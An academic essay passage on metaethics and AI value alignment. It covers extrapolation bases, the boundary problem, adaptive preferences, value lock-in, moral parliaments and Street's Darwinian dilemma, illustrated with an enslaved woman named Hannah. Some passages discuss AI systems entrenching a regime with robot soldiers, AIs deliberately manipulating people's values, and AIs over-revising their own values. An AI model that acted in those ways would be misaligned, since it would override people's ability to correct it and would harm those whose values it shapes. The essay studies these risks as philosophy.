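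One defence of the human base avoids this dispute by treating the base as a peace treaty. Humans are the ones who control what AI systems will care about, and promising to include all of them gives fewer of them a motive to sabotage the project. That is a sensible reason for a treaty, but it doesn't show that the treaty is just. A commenter on Arbital's entry adds that such a treaty would not even give people equal votes. Researchers, investors and regulators could do the most damage if they felt cheated, so a base designed to prevent conflict would give them the most influence.

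### Who decides whom a decision affects

The *all-affected principle* is that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Moret relies on it to answer critics who call his proposal undemocratic. Frederick Whelan described its *boundary problem* in 1983. Somebody has to decide who is affected before the affected people can decide anything, but by the same principle they should make that decision too.

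Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that whom a decision affects can also depend on its outcome. Suppose the colony's assembly votes on whether to start buying captives from a new stretch of the African coast. A yes vote would devastate the people who live there, while a no vote would leave their lives unchanged. If only those actually affected have a right to vote, the people on the coast would gain that right only if the vote had already gone against them. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for a powerful legislature or a superintelligent AI means more or less everybody.

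But who counts as "everybody" is also a choice. The commenter on Arbital's entry lists candidates including every living person, every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, and those who would have been born in the future. Each has supporters, and he thinks none is obvious enough to settle the question.

The boundary problem is serious for anyone who wants the procedure to be neutral throughout. It is less serious in Hannah's case, because every sensible way of drawing the boundary includes her, even if other cases are hard to decide. To exclude her, the planter would have to openly deny that slavery affects her, or openly claim that its effects on her do not matter, instead of inheriting that view as an assumption.

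Animals and machines raise more hard cases. A quarry affects a hillside, but nobody thinks the hillside must be heard, so "affected" has to mean that a being's interests are at stake. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being interests that count. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the capacity for good and bad experiences, consciousness of any kind, and certain desires or forms of agency that may not require consciousness. Humans meet all of these criteria, but an AI system might meet some and not others.

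Moret would admit any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews the work of Jonathan Birch, who makes a more modest proposal for *sentience candidates*, beings for which the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience. He thinks it reckless to create risks of suffering for them without considering what precautions would be proportionate. This proposal offers a crab protection without a vote, but humans decide how much precaution to take, so the crab benefits only if they are conscientious.

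### Beings that cannot speak

Athenian infants could not have argued with Plato, but their crying could have shown that they were cold and hungry. A hen that struggles out of a cage also provides evidence, though somebody has to interpret it. Neither infants nor hens can criticize a principle, and they can vote only through someone who votes on their behalf and who comes from the group whose blind spot is in question.

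Extrapolation might give animals a say, because an AI could model what a hen would want if it understood its situation. Moret argues that humans could not work out their own extrapolated wishes unaided either, so an animal's lack of abstract thought is no reason to leave it out. But a hen that could assess a constitution would have a mind unlike any real hen's, and it is unclear why its opinions should represent hens. Yudkowsky saw the same difficulty with babies. An AI that extrapolated a six-month-old purely from the baby's own psychology might produce a strange super-infant, because the idea that babies should grow into ordinary adults comes from their parents. He preferred to let the extrapolated majority decide what to do about babies.

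This matters less for the simplest wishes. It is hard to believe that an extrapolated hen would want to spend its life in a cage too small to turn round in. Moret relies on such wishes to answer the worry that predators would vote for cruelty. He expects the prey's wish not to suffer to outweigh the predators' wish to hunt, which is plausible as long as the procedure gives more weight to stronger wishes.

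Humans also have a poor record of judging which beings have wishes at all. Moret suggests considering that record when estimating how likely an unfamiliar creature is to be sentient. If people have repeatedly underestimated the sentience of others, they should raise their present estimate. It is hard to know by how much, since people have also attributed minds to rivers and thunderstorms.

### Contentment and complaint

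If the planter does ask Hannah what she thinks, she may say she is content because she is afraid of him, because she has adjusted her hopes to what she can get, or both. Philosophers call preferences adjusted in this way *adaptive preferences*. Sen's example comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows in that society were generally among the worst off.

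A procedure that takes such answers at face value will record the people with the least as the most satisfied. Kitcher's solution is to make sure that people can speak safely and have seen how others live. This is good advice, but someone then has to decide which of Hannah's opinions come from her conditions and which are really hers. Slaveholders made such judgments themselves. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that people who ran away from their owners had a mental disease, which he named drapetomania.

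It seems reasonable to discount contentment more than complaint when the speaker could be punished for complaining. Hannah risks a whipping if she complains and nothing if she doesn't, so a complaint from her is strong evidence and her silence is very weak evidence. This rule relies on facts about who can punish whom, which the planter could accept without first giving up his view of slavery. It does not make every complaint just. The planter will complain bitterly about abolition, but he risks nothing by doing so.

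### Outsiders with blind spots of their own

Consulting distant outsiders helps only where their errors are independent of the group's own, and some errors have been almost universal. An Athenian who asked foreigners about infanticide might have learned something from the Egyptians. If he had asked about slavery, the Egyptians, the Persians and nearly everyone else would have told him that it was normal.

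Consulting the victims of a practice is better than consulting distant strangers, because victims have a reason to notice that it is wrong. But they first notice that it is wrong when done to them. Freed slaves in ancient Rome, for example, often bought slaves of their own. Hannah is right that nobody may own her, but she might still be willing to own somebody else, or give no thought to the hens in the yard.

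Outsiders may also be plainly worse than the group they criticize. A slave trader who visits an abolitionist town is an outsider, and he is affected because abolition costs him money. On Sen's account, the town can let him speak and still reject his arguments, because hearing someone does not mean deferring to him. The planter dismisses Hannah in the same way, believing she is the same kind of visitor. If the town gave the trader a vote instead, it would have to hope that people like him stayed in the minority.

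## The view that no result of reflection should be made final

Several writers think the general answer to path dependence is for people to keep reflecting but never give one result an authority that later people cannot take back. A town that listens to the wrong people, for example, can correct itself later as long as it has settled nothing for good. CEV's Last Judge can stop a result only before the AI acts on it, and these writers want people to be able to stop it afterwards as well.

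*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives a reason to doubt that a moral question should be closed when reflection ends. A person reflecting on her morality stops when she no longer has any urge to change it, and whether she has that urge depends on the morality she has reached. A mistake in the setup can therefore make her stop too early, and she will feel just as finished as if she had got everything right.

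### Decisions that nobody can take back

The planters of 1800 could not have made slavery permanent, even though some wanted to. They died, their children adopted other ideas, and their institutions gradually changed. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, where he works, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, would remove these limits.

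MacAskill's main example is a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution and gives it command of robot police and soldiers. It stores copies in several places so that no single accident can destroy them. Because the working AGIs might drift as they learn, the government periodically reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this with asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the Constitution means. The Constitution of their time required free states to hand back people who had escaped from slavery.

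A government that could choose the next generation's preferences would not need the police, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. Control over the next generation's values could also harm a society without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones learn better theories. If moral views improve in the same way, parents who can permanently set their children's values might end that improvement while wanting only the best for their children.

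In an earlier book, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which eventually sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022) calls three of the underlying claims contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that rigidity follows plasticity. The third is the hardest to support from history, since no society has yet stopped changing. MacAskill argues for it mostly from what future technology would allow.

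MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good future would be. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of destroying itself, then takes the time it needs to decide what to aim for, and only then does things it could not undo. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of *viatopia*, a state of society that is on track for an excellent future without having chosen which one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares aiming for this state to lost hikers climbing to where they can see when they don't know where they should end up. A viatopia would keep many futures possible and have institutions in which better arguments tend to win.

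### Ten metres and a hundred miles

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it, even under reasonably good conditions. This matters because if everyone would reach the same good answer in the end, a long reflection would only postpone it.

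People already agree about a lot, but much of what they agree on is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only getting what you want matters will both build hospitals. With far better technology, the first might aim for unbroken bliss in which nobody has many wishes left, and the second would think such lives had gone wrong. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whatever directions they take, but after a hundred miles, a five-degree difference in direction puts them nearly nine miles apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse think humanity has done so little moral reflection that it is still in its first ten metres.

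Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and presumably few of them feel forced to.

Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. People who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has been moving towards the right ones. And much of the progress happened because the people who were wronged protested, organized and went on strike. Chickens can do none of these things, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Hannah can at least refuse to say that she is content, but engineers could one day design digital workers that enjoy serving and never complain.

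If moral realism is true, the correct view may seem alien to most people, so they might learn it without caring, or avoid learning it. If idealizing subjectivism is true, nothing outside people leads them to the same view, so many details would have to match by luck for them to agree. Even two people who both became utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of the vast range of possible experiences is best. They would also have to resolve their own inconsistencies in similar ways and give simplicity the same weight against intuition.

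This is a strong argument against expecting agreement on the best possible future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is a narrow target. It is a much weaker argument against expecting agreement on gross wrongs, because two people who will never agree on how to fill a galaxy with happy minds could still both refuse to own Hannah.

Disagreement can also tempt people to seize power. If reflection would lead everyone else somewhere worse by your standards, you might want to make your own result final before they do. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply with an example. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power and multiply it by a hundred. By your standards, the future improves by about a ten-millionth of what it would be worth if you had all the power. If people do tend to converge, the future is worth far more, and ordinary work to improve it should achieve more than your extra power would.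 But they grant an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, and these people are also the most able to make their own values permanent.

### Arguments that are too persuasive

Reflection might also damage the judgment it is supposed to improve. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the programmer Wei Dai compares human values to image classifiers, which may work on ordinary photographs but fail on unusual ones. Someone who searches for mistakes can also find tiny changes to a photograph that make the classifier label a panda a gibbon. Dai sees no reason to think human values are more robust.

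An AI that sincerely wants to help could therefore do harm by giving people great power before their moral ideas have caught up. It could search for whatever they like best until it finds something their judgment can't handle. It could also, at their request, write moral arguments that are wrong but almost irresistible. The other problem Dai raises is that AIs could do such things deliberately, for an owner who gains by changing what other people value. Making the outcome of such a reflection permanent would make the damage permanent too.

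A commenter replying to Dai thinks that reflection is dangerous and that instinct is the check on it. Someone whose grand theory says that a golden age requires killing a whole class of people may still feel that this is wrong. Likewise, the twinge the planter feels when he separates a family is a better guide than his theory of who deserves liberty. But instinct is a weaker check on familiar horrors than on new ones. The neighbour, for example, grew up with slavery and feels no twinge.

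### A quilt instead of a telescope

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the search for a single hidden human goal. They object to what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the assumption that people with enough time, information, reasoning ability and freedom would end up with the same values. They compare it with Euclid's parallel axiom. Geometers who replaced that axiom got other consistent geometries, which suit curved surfaces, and Leibo and colleagues think AI safety can similarly do without convergence.

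They point out that many disagreements have persisted despite education, information and time to think. They also argue that people can't easily reduce their morality to a shared core, because members of a community can't tell which of its rules cooperation depends on and which are mere custom, since breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. Even preventing human extinction requires contested values once someone asks what sacrifices are acceptable or which parts of human life must survive, and many cultures rank sacred values above survival.

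Persistent disagreement under real conditions is only modest evidence about ideal ones, which nobody has ever been in. But Leibo and colleagues don't need to prove that ideal reflectors would disagree. They can say that people have to live together in the meantime, and that they have usually managed it through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. The philosopher Richard Rorty compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt, as opposed to seeing something deep and true more clearly. Following him, they would have AI systems fit the norms of the setting they work in. An assistant for comedy writers may risk an offensive joke, and one for technical support may not. They recommend four principles:

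- giving AI systems rich information about their surroundings
- letting communities shape the systems they use, within broader social limits
- updating the systems continually from approval and disapproval
- spreading authority over them among many overlapping bodies

Slavery is a hard case for this approach. Before 1861, the United States was in some ways such a quilt. Each state made its own law on slavery, and Congress kept the peace with compromises in 1820 and 1850. The 1850 compromise included a harsher law for returning people who escaped. These compromises managed conflict among people who had the power to threaten it, and Hannah did not. Leibo and colleagues deny that their approach permits everything, since societies that tolerate many ways of life also condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. But they describe these condemnations as widely held norms that particular societies have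 constructed, and in 1800 most slaveholding societies had no such norm against slavery.

### A parliament of moral theories

A person can also give weight to several rival moral theories without settling on one. In Bostrom and Ord's *moral parliament*, she imagines that each theory she takes seriously has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad recommend a parliamentary approach for AI systems.

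Suppose the planter's neighbour inherits an estate and the people enslaved on it. She has 60 percent credence in a theory that puts the rights of owners first and 40 percent in one that puts the relief of suffering first. Of her 100 delegates, 60 therefore represent the first theory and 40 the second. They have to decide whether to sell some children to pay a debt, and whether to plant the river field with sugar or let the enslaved families grow food there.

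| Theory | Delegates | Value of winning on the children | Value of winning on the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 60 | 20 (sell them) | 100 (sugar) |
| Mercy | 40 | 100 (keep families together) | 30 (food) |

Under plain majority voting, the property delegates would win both votes and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each vote is a lottery, in which an option with 60 votes has a 60 percent chance of winning, though in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Without a deal, the property delegates expect 0.6 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 72, and the mercy delegates expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 52. If the property delegates vote to keep the families together and the mercy delegates vote for sugar, each side is certain to get what it cares about most, which is worth 100. They therefore make the deal, and the children stay with their families.

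Small groups of delegates can also affect the outcome. Suppose the neighbour moves 5 percent of her credence from mercy to the theory that nobody may own anyone. The five new delegates want people on the estate to have the right to buy their freedom, and refusing this is worth only 4 to the property delegates. The five offer to vote for sugar, which raises its chance from 95 to 100 percent and is worth 5 to the property delegates. The property delegates accept, so Hannah's cousin on the estate can start saving to buy freedom.

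If the neighbour has never taken the theory seriously, however, it gets no delegates. Nobody in the chamber raises the question of buying freedom or notices that a delegate is missing. She could reserve seats for theories she hasn't thought of, but their delegates wouldn't know what to ask for. At most they could vote against anything she couldn't undo later.

Real people with different values can bargain in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a familiar kind of good life and a few want as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Thinking about such trades helped persuade MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent.

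Like the parliament, the trades could leave out the correct view if only a few people hold power and none of them supports it. Bargaining also invites threats. The planter could threaten to sell every child on his land unless the abolitionists paid him, and those who care most about the children would have the most to lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked into threats deeply, but warn that spending even a small share of resources on carrying them out could destroy most of the future's value.

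### A floor under people's wishes

People without a delegate would be safer if some actions were forbidden no matter what anyone wanted. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes a fixed floor of constraints for AI systems because large populations hold values that Kazeev and Phan think no AI should serve, such as support for caste segregation or wife-beating. Under their proposal, an AI pursues competence, meaning that it tries to solve the user's actual problem. But it may never give up factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for a better result, and it can always refuse. It may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Above the floor, it should adapt to local values, such as how much adult children owe their parents.

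They object to CEV because its standard is still what people would want. Suppose extrapolated humanity approved of doctors who exaggerate a treatment's chances so that patients keep taking it. An AI that followed CEV would then deceive patients, while theirs would refuse, regardless of what extrapolated people wanted. They trust the floor more because each part can be tested by something other than approval. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, and honesty against the system's own estimates. Lawfulness can be checked by whether officials apply predictable rules to everyone.

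Kazeev and Phan grant that their choice of floor comes from a particular tradition, so it may have a blind spot. In 1800, the demand for accuracy would have helped, because the AI could not have told the planter that enslaved people feel less pain. The demand for lawfulness is more troubling. By the rule of law, Kazeev and Phan mean predictable and impersonal rules. They say that a statute can be unjust, but a slave code can be perfectly predictable. The AI could refuse to help the planter, since the floor doesn't require it to carry out every lawful request. But it could not help anyone evade "legitimate adjudication", so whether it could help Hannah escape a court that would send her back depends on whether that court is legitimate, which can't be settled by how predictable its rules are.

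Their remedy is to publish the floor in successive versions, with reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Someone then has to rule on the challenges. If a majority's considered wishes can change the floor, it can't reliably limit those wishes as intended, but if they can't change it, the drafters' blind spots will last until the drafters notice them.

### What waiting costs

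In 1787, the drafters of the US Constitution postponed a decision on the African slave trade. They barred Congress from banning it before 1808 and ruled out any earlier amendment of that clause. While the question remained open, traders landed tens of thousands more captives.

Defenders of openness can reply that they oppose only irreversible steps. Emancipation is reversible, because a later generation could bring slavery back, but nobody can give Hannah back her thirties. By this reasoning, people should free her first and debate afterwards. The reply is persuasive, but it requires them to count her lost years as an irreversible loss, whereas the planter would count his lost estate.

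Keeping options open is itself a value choice. MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down to gain wisdom and security. About 60 million people die each year. If faster progress would have prevented a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. How much caution this justifies depends on how much weight people in later centuries should have. He answers that some things, such as knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe, are useful to a society whatever it turns out to want. This makes openness less partisan than a utopia, though not neutral. Most people today consider slavery a settled question and would not want to keep it available as an option, but the neighbour would also have considered it settled, in favour of slavery.

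### Who keeps the options open

Keeping options open also requires someone to stop people from closing them, perhaps for centuries. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson doubts that one AI will suddenly take over, and adds that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years.

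MacAskill wants the institutions of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Whoever protects them might use the same kind of AGI that could enforce any other constitution. If planters had written the rules for an open debate in 1800, they would have decided who could take part, and an AGI enforcing those rules would have kept Hannah out.

Leibo and colleagues would spread power among many centres so that none can dominate. This guards against a single global mistake but not against local ones. MacAskill points out that a country could use AGI to fix its own constitution, which might last as long as the country kept a stable share of global power. The planter's colony could then keep slavery indefinitely while the rest of the world went on debating. In the nineteenth century, many countries gave up the slave trade and slavery because Britain pressed them to. If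 no country had been strong enough to press them, the people enslaved in those countries would have had to free themselves or wait for their owners to change their minds.

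## Whether a value that survives ideal reflection can still be wrong

Suppose the planter's colony never makes its law on slavery final. For centuries its citizens learn every relevant fact, listen to Hannah and remove each inconsistency they find, yet most of them still end up believing that only their own kind has any claim to liberty. Philosophers disagree about whether the citizens could still be wrong at that point. The natural description, that reflection has failed to correct their error, assumes that they are.

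### What makes a value an error

Moral realists can say that a value is wrong even if it survives ideal reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that for realists, moral truths don't depend even on the attitudes people would have after reflection. A value that passes every test of reflection can therefore be wrong, just as a consistent theory of the planets can be false.

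The philosopher Sharon Street rejects realism. She is a *constructivist*, and thinks a person has reason to do whatever follows from what they already value, once they have worked it out consistently. People can still be mistaken on this view. In one of Street's examples, Ann cares above all about counting blades of grass but sees no reason to buy a calculator. She is wrong about the calculator by her own standards, but those standards can't be used to show that she is wrong to care about grass. In the same way, a planter who defends slavery with a false belief about the people he owns is mistaken by his own standards, but his descendants, who defend it with no false beliefs left, are not mistaken by theirs. Idealizing subjectivists reach the same verdict.

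Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, agree that reasons come from a person's own standpoint, but think every rational standpoint commits its owner to morality. If they are right, the citizens must have made a mistake in their reasoning, even if nobody has found it.

One could try to set a fixed standard without realism by defining "right" in terms of the values people have now, so that the word keeps its meaning even if their values change. Street answers that other people can do the same with their own values. If planters and abolitionists each define "right" this way in 1800, both can speak truly when they disagree about slavery, because they mean different things by the word. Arbital's definition of "right" as the result of extrapolating our current way of making decisions has the same problem, unless everyone's extrapolation gives the same result.

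### Gibbard's Caligula

Allan Gibbard invented a harder case than the planter in 1999, while discussing Korsgaard's lectures. His Caligula wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts, reasons without error, feels no remorse, and has no wish to be different. Gibbard asks whether Caligula has any reason to stop, whereas Kelly and McGrath used their killer to ask whether following a method makes a view reasonable.

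A realist can say that Caligula has a reason to act differently but is blind to it. Most people would like to be able to say this. But Caligula could never discover this reason by thinking about what he values, so the realist can condemn him but can't say anything that would move him.

Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that Caligula is wrong by his own standards. When he acts on a desire, he treats it as worth acting on. She thinks it is worth acting on because a being who can reflect and choose has endorsed it. So he must value his capacity to reflect and choose, which she calls his humanity. She adds that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so he cannot treat humanity as a source of reasons in himself and ignore it in the people he tortures. This last claim is the weak point, because Caligula could agree that his humanity gives him reasons and his victims'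 humanity gives them reasons, and see nothing inconsistent in acting only on his own reasons.

Korsgaard's argument has more force against the planter. He treats his neighbours' purposes as reasons to help them, so he accepts that another person's humanity can make a claim on him. He then has to explain why Hannah's humanity does not, since she can reflect and choose as well as he can. He could reply that he helps his neighbours because of the kind of people they are, not because of their humanity. That reply is consistent unless Korsgaard is right about where his reasons come from.

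Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), says that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, with all the relevant true beliefs and coherent desires. He expects all fully rational people to agree on this. If they wouldn't, he thinks, nobody has the kind of reasons that people assume when they talk about morality. So if a fully rational Caligula is possible, everyone's moral reasons are in doubt. Smith could say that a fully rational person cares about others, which would exclude Caligula, but then the definition of "rational" would already include the concern that reflection was supposed to produce.

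Street (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009) accepts that people like Caligula are possible. She calls them *ideally coherent eccentrics* and argues that they seem absurd because readers don't imagine them fully. Almost any human being who enjoyed torture would have other concerns that conflicted with it. Someone with no such concerns would be more like an intelligent alien than a Roman emperor, and it is less surprising that an alien has no reason to share human concerns. His victims would still have excellent reasons of their own to lock him up.

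The paper's title refers to a man imagined by Derek Parfit, who is as indifferent as Hapless to pain on future Tuesdays. Street points out that if he starts caring about the pain at midnight, when Tuesday begins, his Monday self will happily schedule agony that his Tuesday self regrets, and the two will conflict. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that she has considered only two ways of filling in the story and proposes another. Whichever way is best, such an inner conflict would not provide an objection to Caligula or the planter's descendants, whose desires don't change from day to day.

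According to a commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), Street's answer also separates moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. This lets people keep calling Caligula's tortures immoral while admitting that he has no reason to stop. The commenter thinks this may concede a lot, because if torture is immoral whatever anyone's attitudes are, then there are independent moral truths after all, even if they don't give everyone reasons. The citizens of the colony could then agree that slavery is immoral and ask why they should care.

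Some constructivists want a standard wider than one person's values. exapologist suggests that reasons depend on the basic values of a species and so hold for all its members. Maclure defends a constructivism that gives a role to the history of people reasoning together. Caligula would probably fail either standard. The planter is harder to exclude, because favouring one's own kind is very common among humans, and much of the reasoning people had done together by 1800 supported his view.

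### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's main argument against realism concerns ordinary human values. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, look after their own children, and return favours. Almost nobody thinks that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it. These attitudes are what one would expect if natural selection had shaped them, and chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of them. Street claims that people inherit tendencies rather than moral judgments, such as a tendency to feel that a threat to a child calls for action, and that these tendencies influence the judgments they make later. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might have felt a strong urge to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not have resented them for it.

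She offers the argument on the condition that this evolutionary story is roughly right:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped the values from which human reflection starts.
2. If moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes, then selection either had no connection with them or led people towards them.
3. Suppose that it had no connection. Trusting our values is then like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A few boats might arrive by luck, but most of our moral judgments are probably false.
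4. Reflection cannot correct the course, because people can assess a value only by relying on other values. If the whole stock is distorted, so are the tools for sorting it.
5. Suppose instead that selection led people towards moral truths, because ancestors who grasped them left more descendants. This is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a simpler one. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for their children, whether or not the thought was true.
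6. So a realist has to accept either that most moral judgments are probably false or an inferior scientific explanation.

The fourth step applies the garbage-in objection to the whole species. Street responds by giving up realism. If the truth about a person's reasons is whatever she would judge in reflective equilibrium, her evolved starting values help determine that truth and so cannot lead her away from it. Dale and Saad observe that nobody thinks the odd history of table manners shows that people are wrong about etiquette.

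An awkward consequence of this solution is that the planter can become a constructivist and stop worrying about where his view of who deserves liberty came from. One of Street's examples of an evolved tendency is treating members of an out-group worse than one's own group, which probably helped our ancestors by directing their help to relatives and people likely to return it. If the planter is a realist, this should worry him, because the tendency explains his view without assuming that the view is true. As a constructivist, he need only ask whether the view survives reflection.

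### What realists reply

Some realists argue that selection led people towards moral truths. Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons just as giraffes evolved long necks. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this kind of link between selection and moral truth are flawed. Street thinks this view cannot explain the tendency to mistreat out-groups, which many people now regard as a moral mistake. A realist could answer that eyesight also evolved to detect real things and still produces illusions. This is fair, but someone then has to identify the moral illusions, and a slave-owning planter will pick different ones from an abolitionist.

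Another suggestion is that moral insight is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, as the ability to do astrophysics is. Street replies that a specialized ability to detect independent moral truths is no more likely than the eye to have arisen by accident. If it grew out of a more basic ability to detect them, that ability needs explaining too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer avoid some of this difficulty by arguing that evolution undermines self-interested values but not universal benevolence. This would help Hannah a great deal, provided that universal benevolence has a better source than the evolved sympathies people feel for those close to them.

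Naturalists hold that moral facts are ordinary natural facts, which our ancestors could have learned to detect as they learned to detect predators. But people still have to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, and Street points out that they do this by consulting the moral judgments they already have. A planter who does this might conclude that goodness is whatever helps his own kind to flourish. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson answers her criticism of naturalists and argues that people know many moral truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane objects that even if people know such truths, knowing them does not settle what to do. The planter might learn that he ought, in Williamson's sense, to free Hannah and still wonder whether to do it.

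Realists often treat pain as their safest example, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street defines a pain as a sensation that the creature feeling it unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop. If realists reject that definition, they must allow that a drugged patient could enjoy his pain, and it is hard to believe that he would still have a reason to end it. If they accept it, the creature's own reaction is part of what makes the sensation a pain. Street concludes that the badness of pain depends on attitudes either way. Even if she is wrong, the example does little to help Hannah, because Street considers only whether pain is bad for the person who feels it, and the planter may already agree that Hannah's pain is bad for Hannah.

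Another reply accepts Street's biology but adds a moral assumption. David Enoch proposes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, many of the judgments that selection favoured because they helped people survive will be true, even though selection never depended on their truth. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, considers whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this is true, evolution has given people many true beliefs by making them value pleasure and avoid pain. If it is false, people are badly mistaken about value, and realists should accept the sceptical conclusion. In both cases, Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had.

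The obvious objection is that the reply assumes a moral truth in order to show that people can know moral truths. Street later compared realists to someone who insists that she has won the lottery when she knows only that she bought a ticket. Parfit thought it was unfair to demand a test that assumes no moral truths. Nobody could show that a clock is right without assuming something about the time, but this does not show that the clock is wrong. The lottery comparison also assumes that every coherent set of values is equally likely to be correct, as every ticket is equally likely to win. A realist can deny this and say that pain is far more likely to be bad than good.

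These replies seem good enough to let an abolitionist keep her belief that slavery is wrong. But the planter can copy them. He can assume that the flourishing of his own kind is what matters, note that evolution led his ancestors to favour their kind, and conclude that his values are mostly right. A realist will say that the planter's argument has the same form as hers but starts from a false assumption. She may well be right, but the planter could not discover this by examining the form of his argument.

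### Debunking and the values of an AI

Dale and Saad ask what arguments like Street's mean for people choosing the values of a powerful AI. They compare learning where a value came from to learning that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have grounds for holding it. They think such arguments matter even if they are unsound. An engineer who has strong but misleading evidence that her values are mistaken should not simply build them into a machine.

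Relying on a procedure does not remove the problem. If evolution has discredited all our values, it has also discredited our judgment that one procedure is better than another, or that an AI should follow the true moral theory, whatever that is. Narrower arguments could still change the procedure. If people leave digital minds out of the extrapolation base because of a bias that evolved for choosing allies, the exclusion loses its support. Beliefs about what makes a procedure fair may also come from evolved biases.

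Dale and Saad also doubt that constructivism protects an AI project from these arguments. Whether morality depends on attitudes may itself be a question whose answer doesn't depend on attitudes, and evolution could have distorted people's judgment about that too. Learning evolutionary facts can also change what someone would believe after reflection. Suppose a man thinks it is always wrong to waste food, but would give up this belief if he knew how it had evolved. A constructivist who defines moral truth by fully informed reflection must then say that his current belief is wrong.

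An AI could respond to such arguments by revising its values too little or too much. If its designers keep the arguments out of training, it may meet them after release and change its values. If they teach it to reject tribal prejudices because of their origin, it may go on to reject loyalty to friends and family, which has a similar origin. It might also look for debunking arguments against the values it finds hardest to satisfy. Dale and Saad conclude that it is better for an AI to revise its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it later. The wrong revisions could make a safe AI dangerous, and even the right amount of revision would not make a dangerous AI safe.

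This is why their AI parliament, made up of systems with different outlooks, could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They suggest testing the idea by giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories and invented evidence that people's belief that early death is bad has a discreditable evolutionary origin. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a fictional man for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would save him. The proposal assumes that wrongly failing to act is safer than wrongly acting, which Dale and Saad admit is not always true, for example in highway driving. It would not have been true of slavery in 1800 either, since a parliament that needed broad agreement to act would have left Hannah enslaved.

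### What disagreement and agreement would show

Suppose the planter's descendants and Hannah's descendants all complete ideal reflection and still disagree about slavery. A realist would conclude that at least one side is wrong, and that ideal reflection does not always lead to the truth. Korsgaard would suspect that somebody had reasoned badly. So would Smith, but if there were no mistake to find, he would have to conclude that nobody has moral reasons. An idealizing subjectivist would conclude only that the two families had started with different values. But even a subjectivist can say that either side of a disagreement between real people may be mistaken by its own standards, because neither has finished reflecting.

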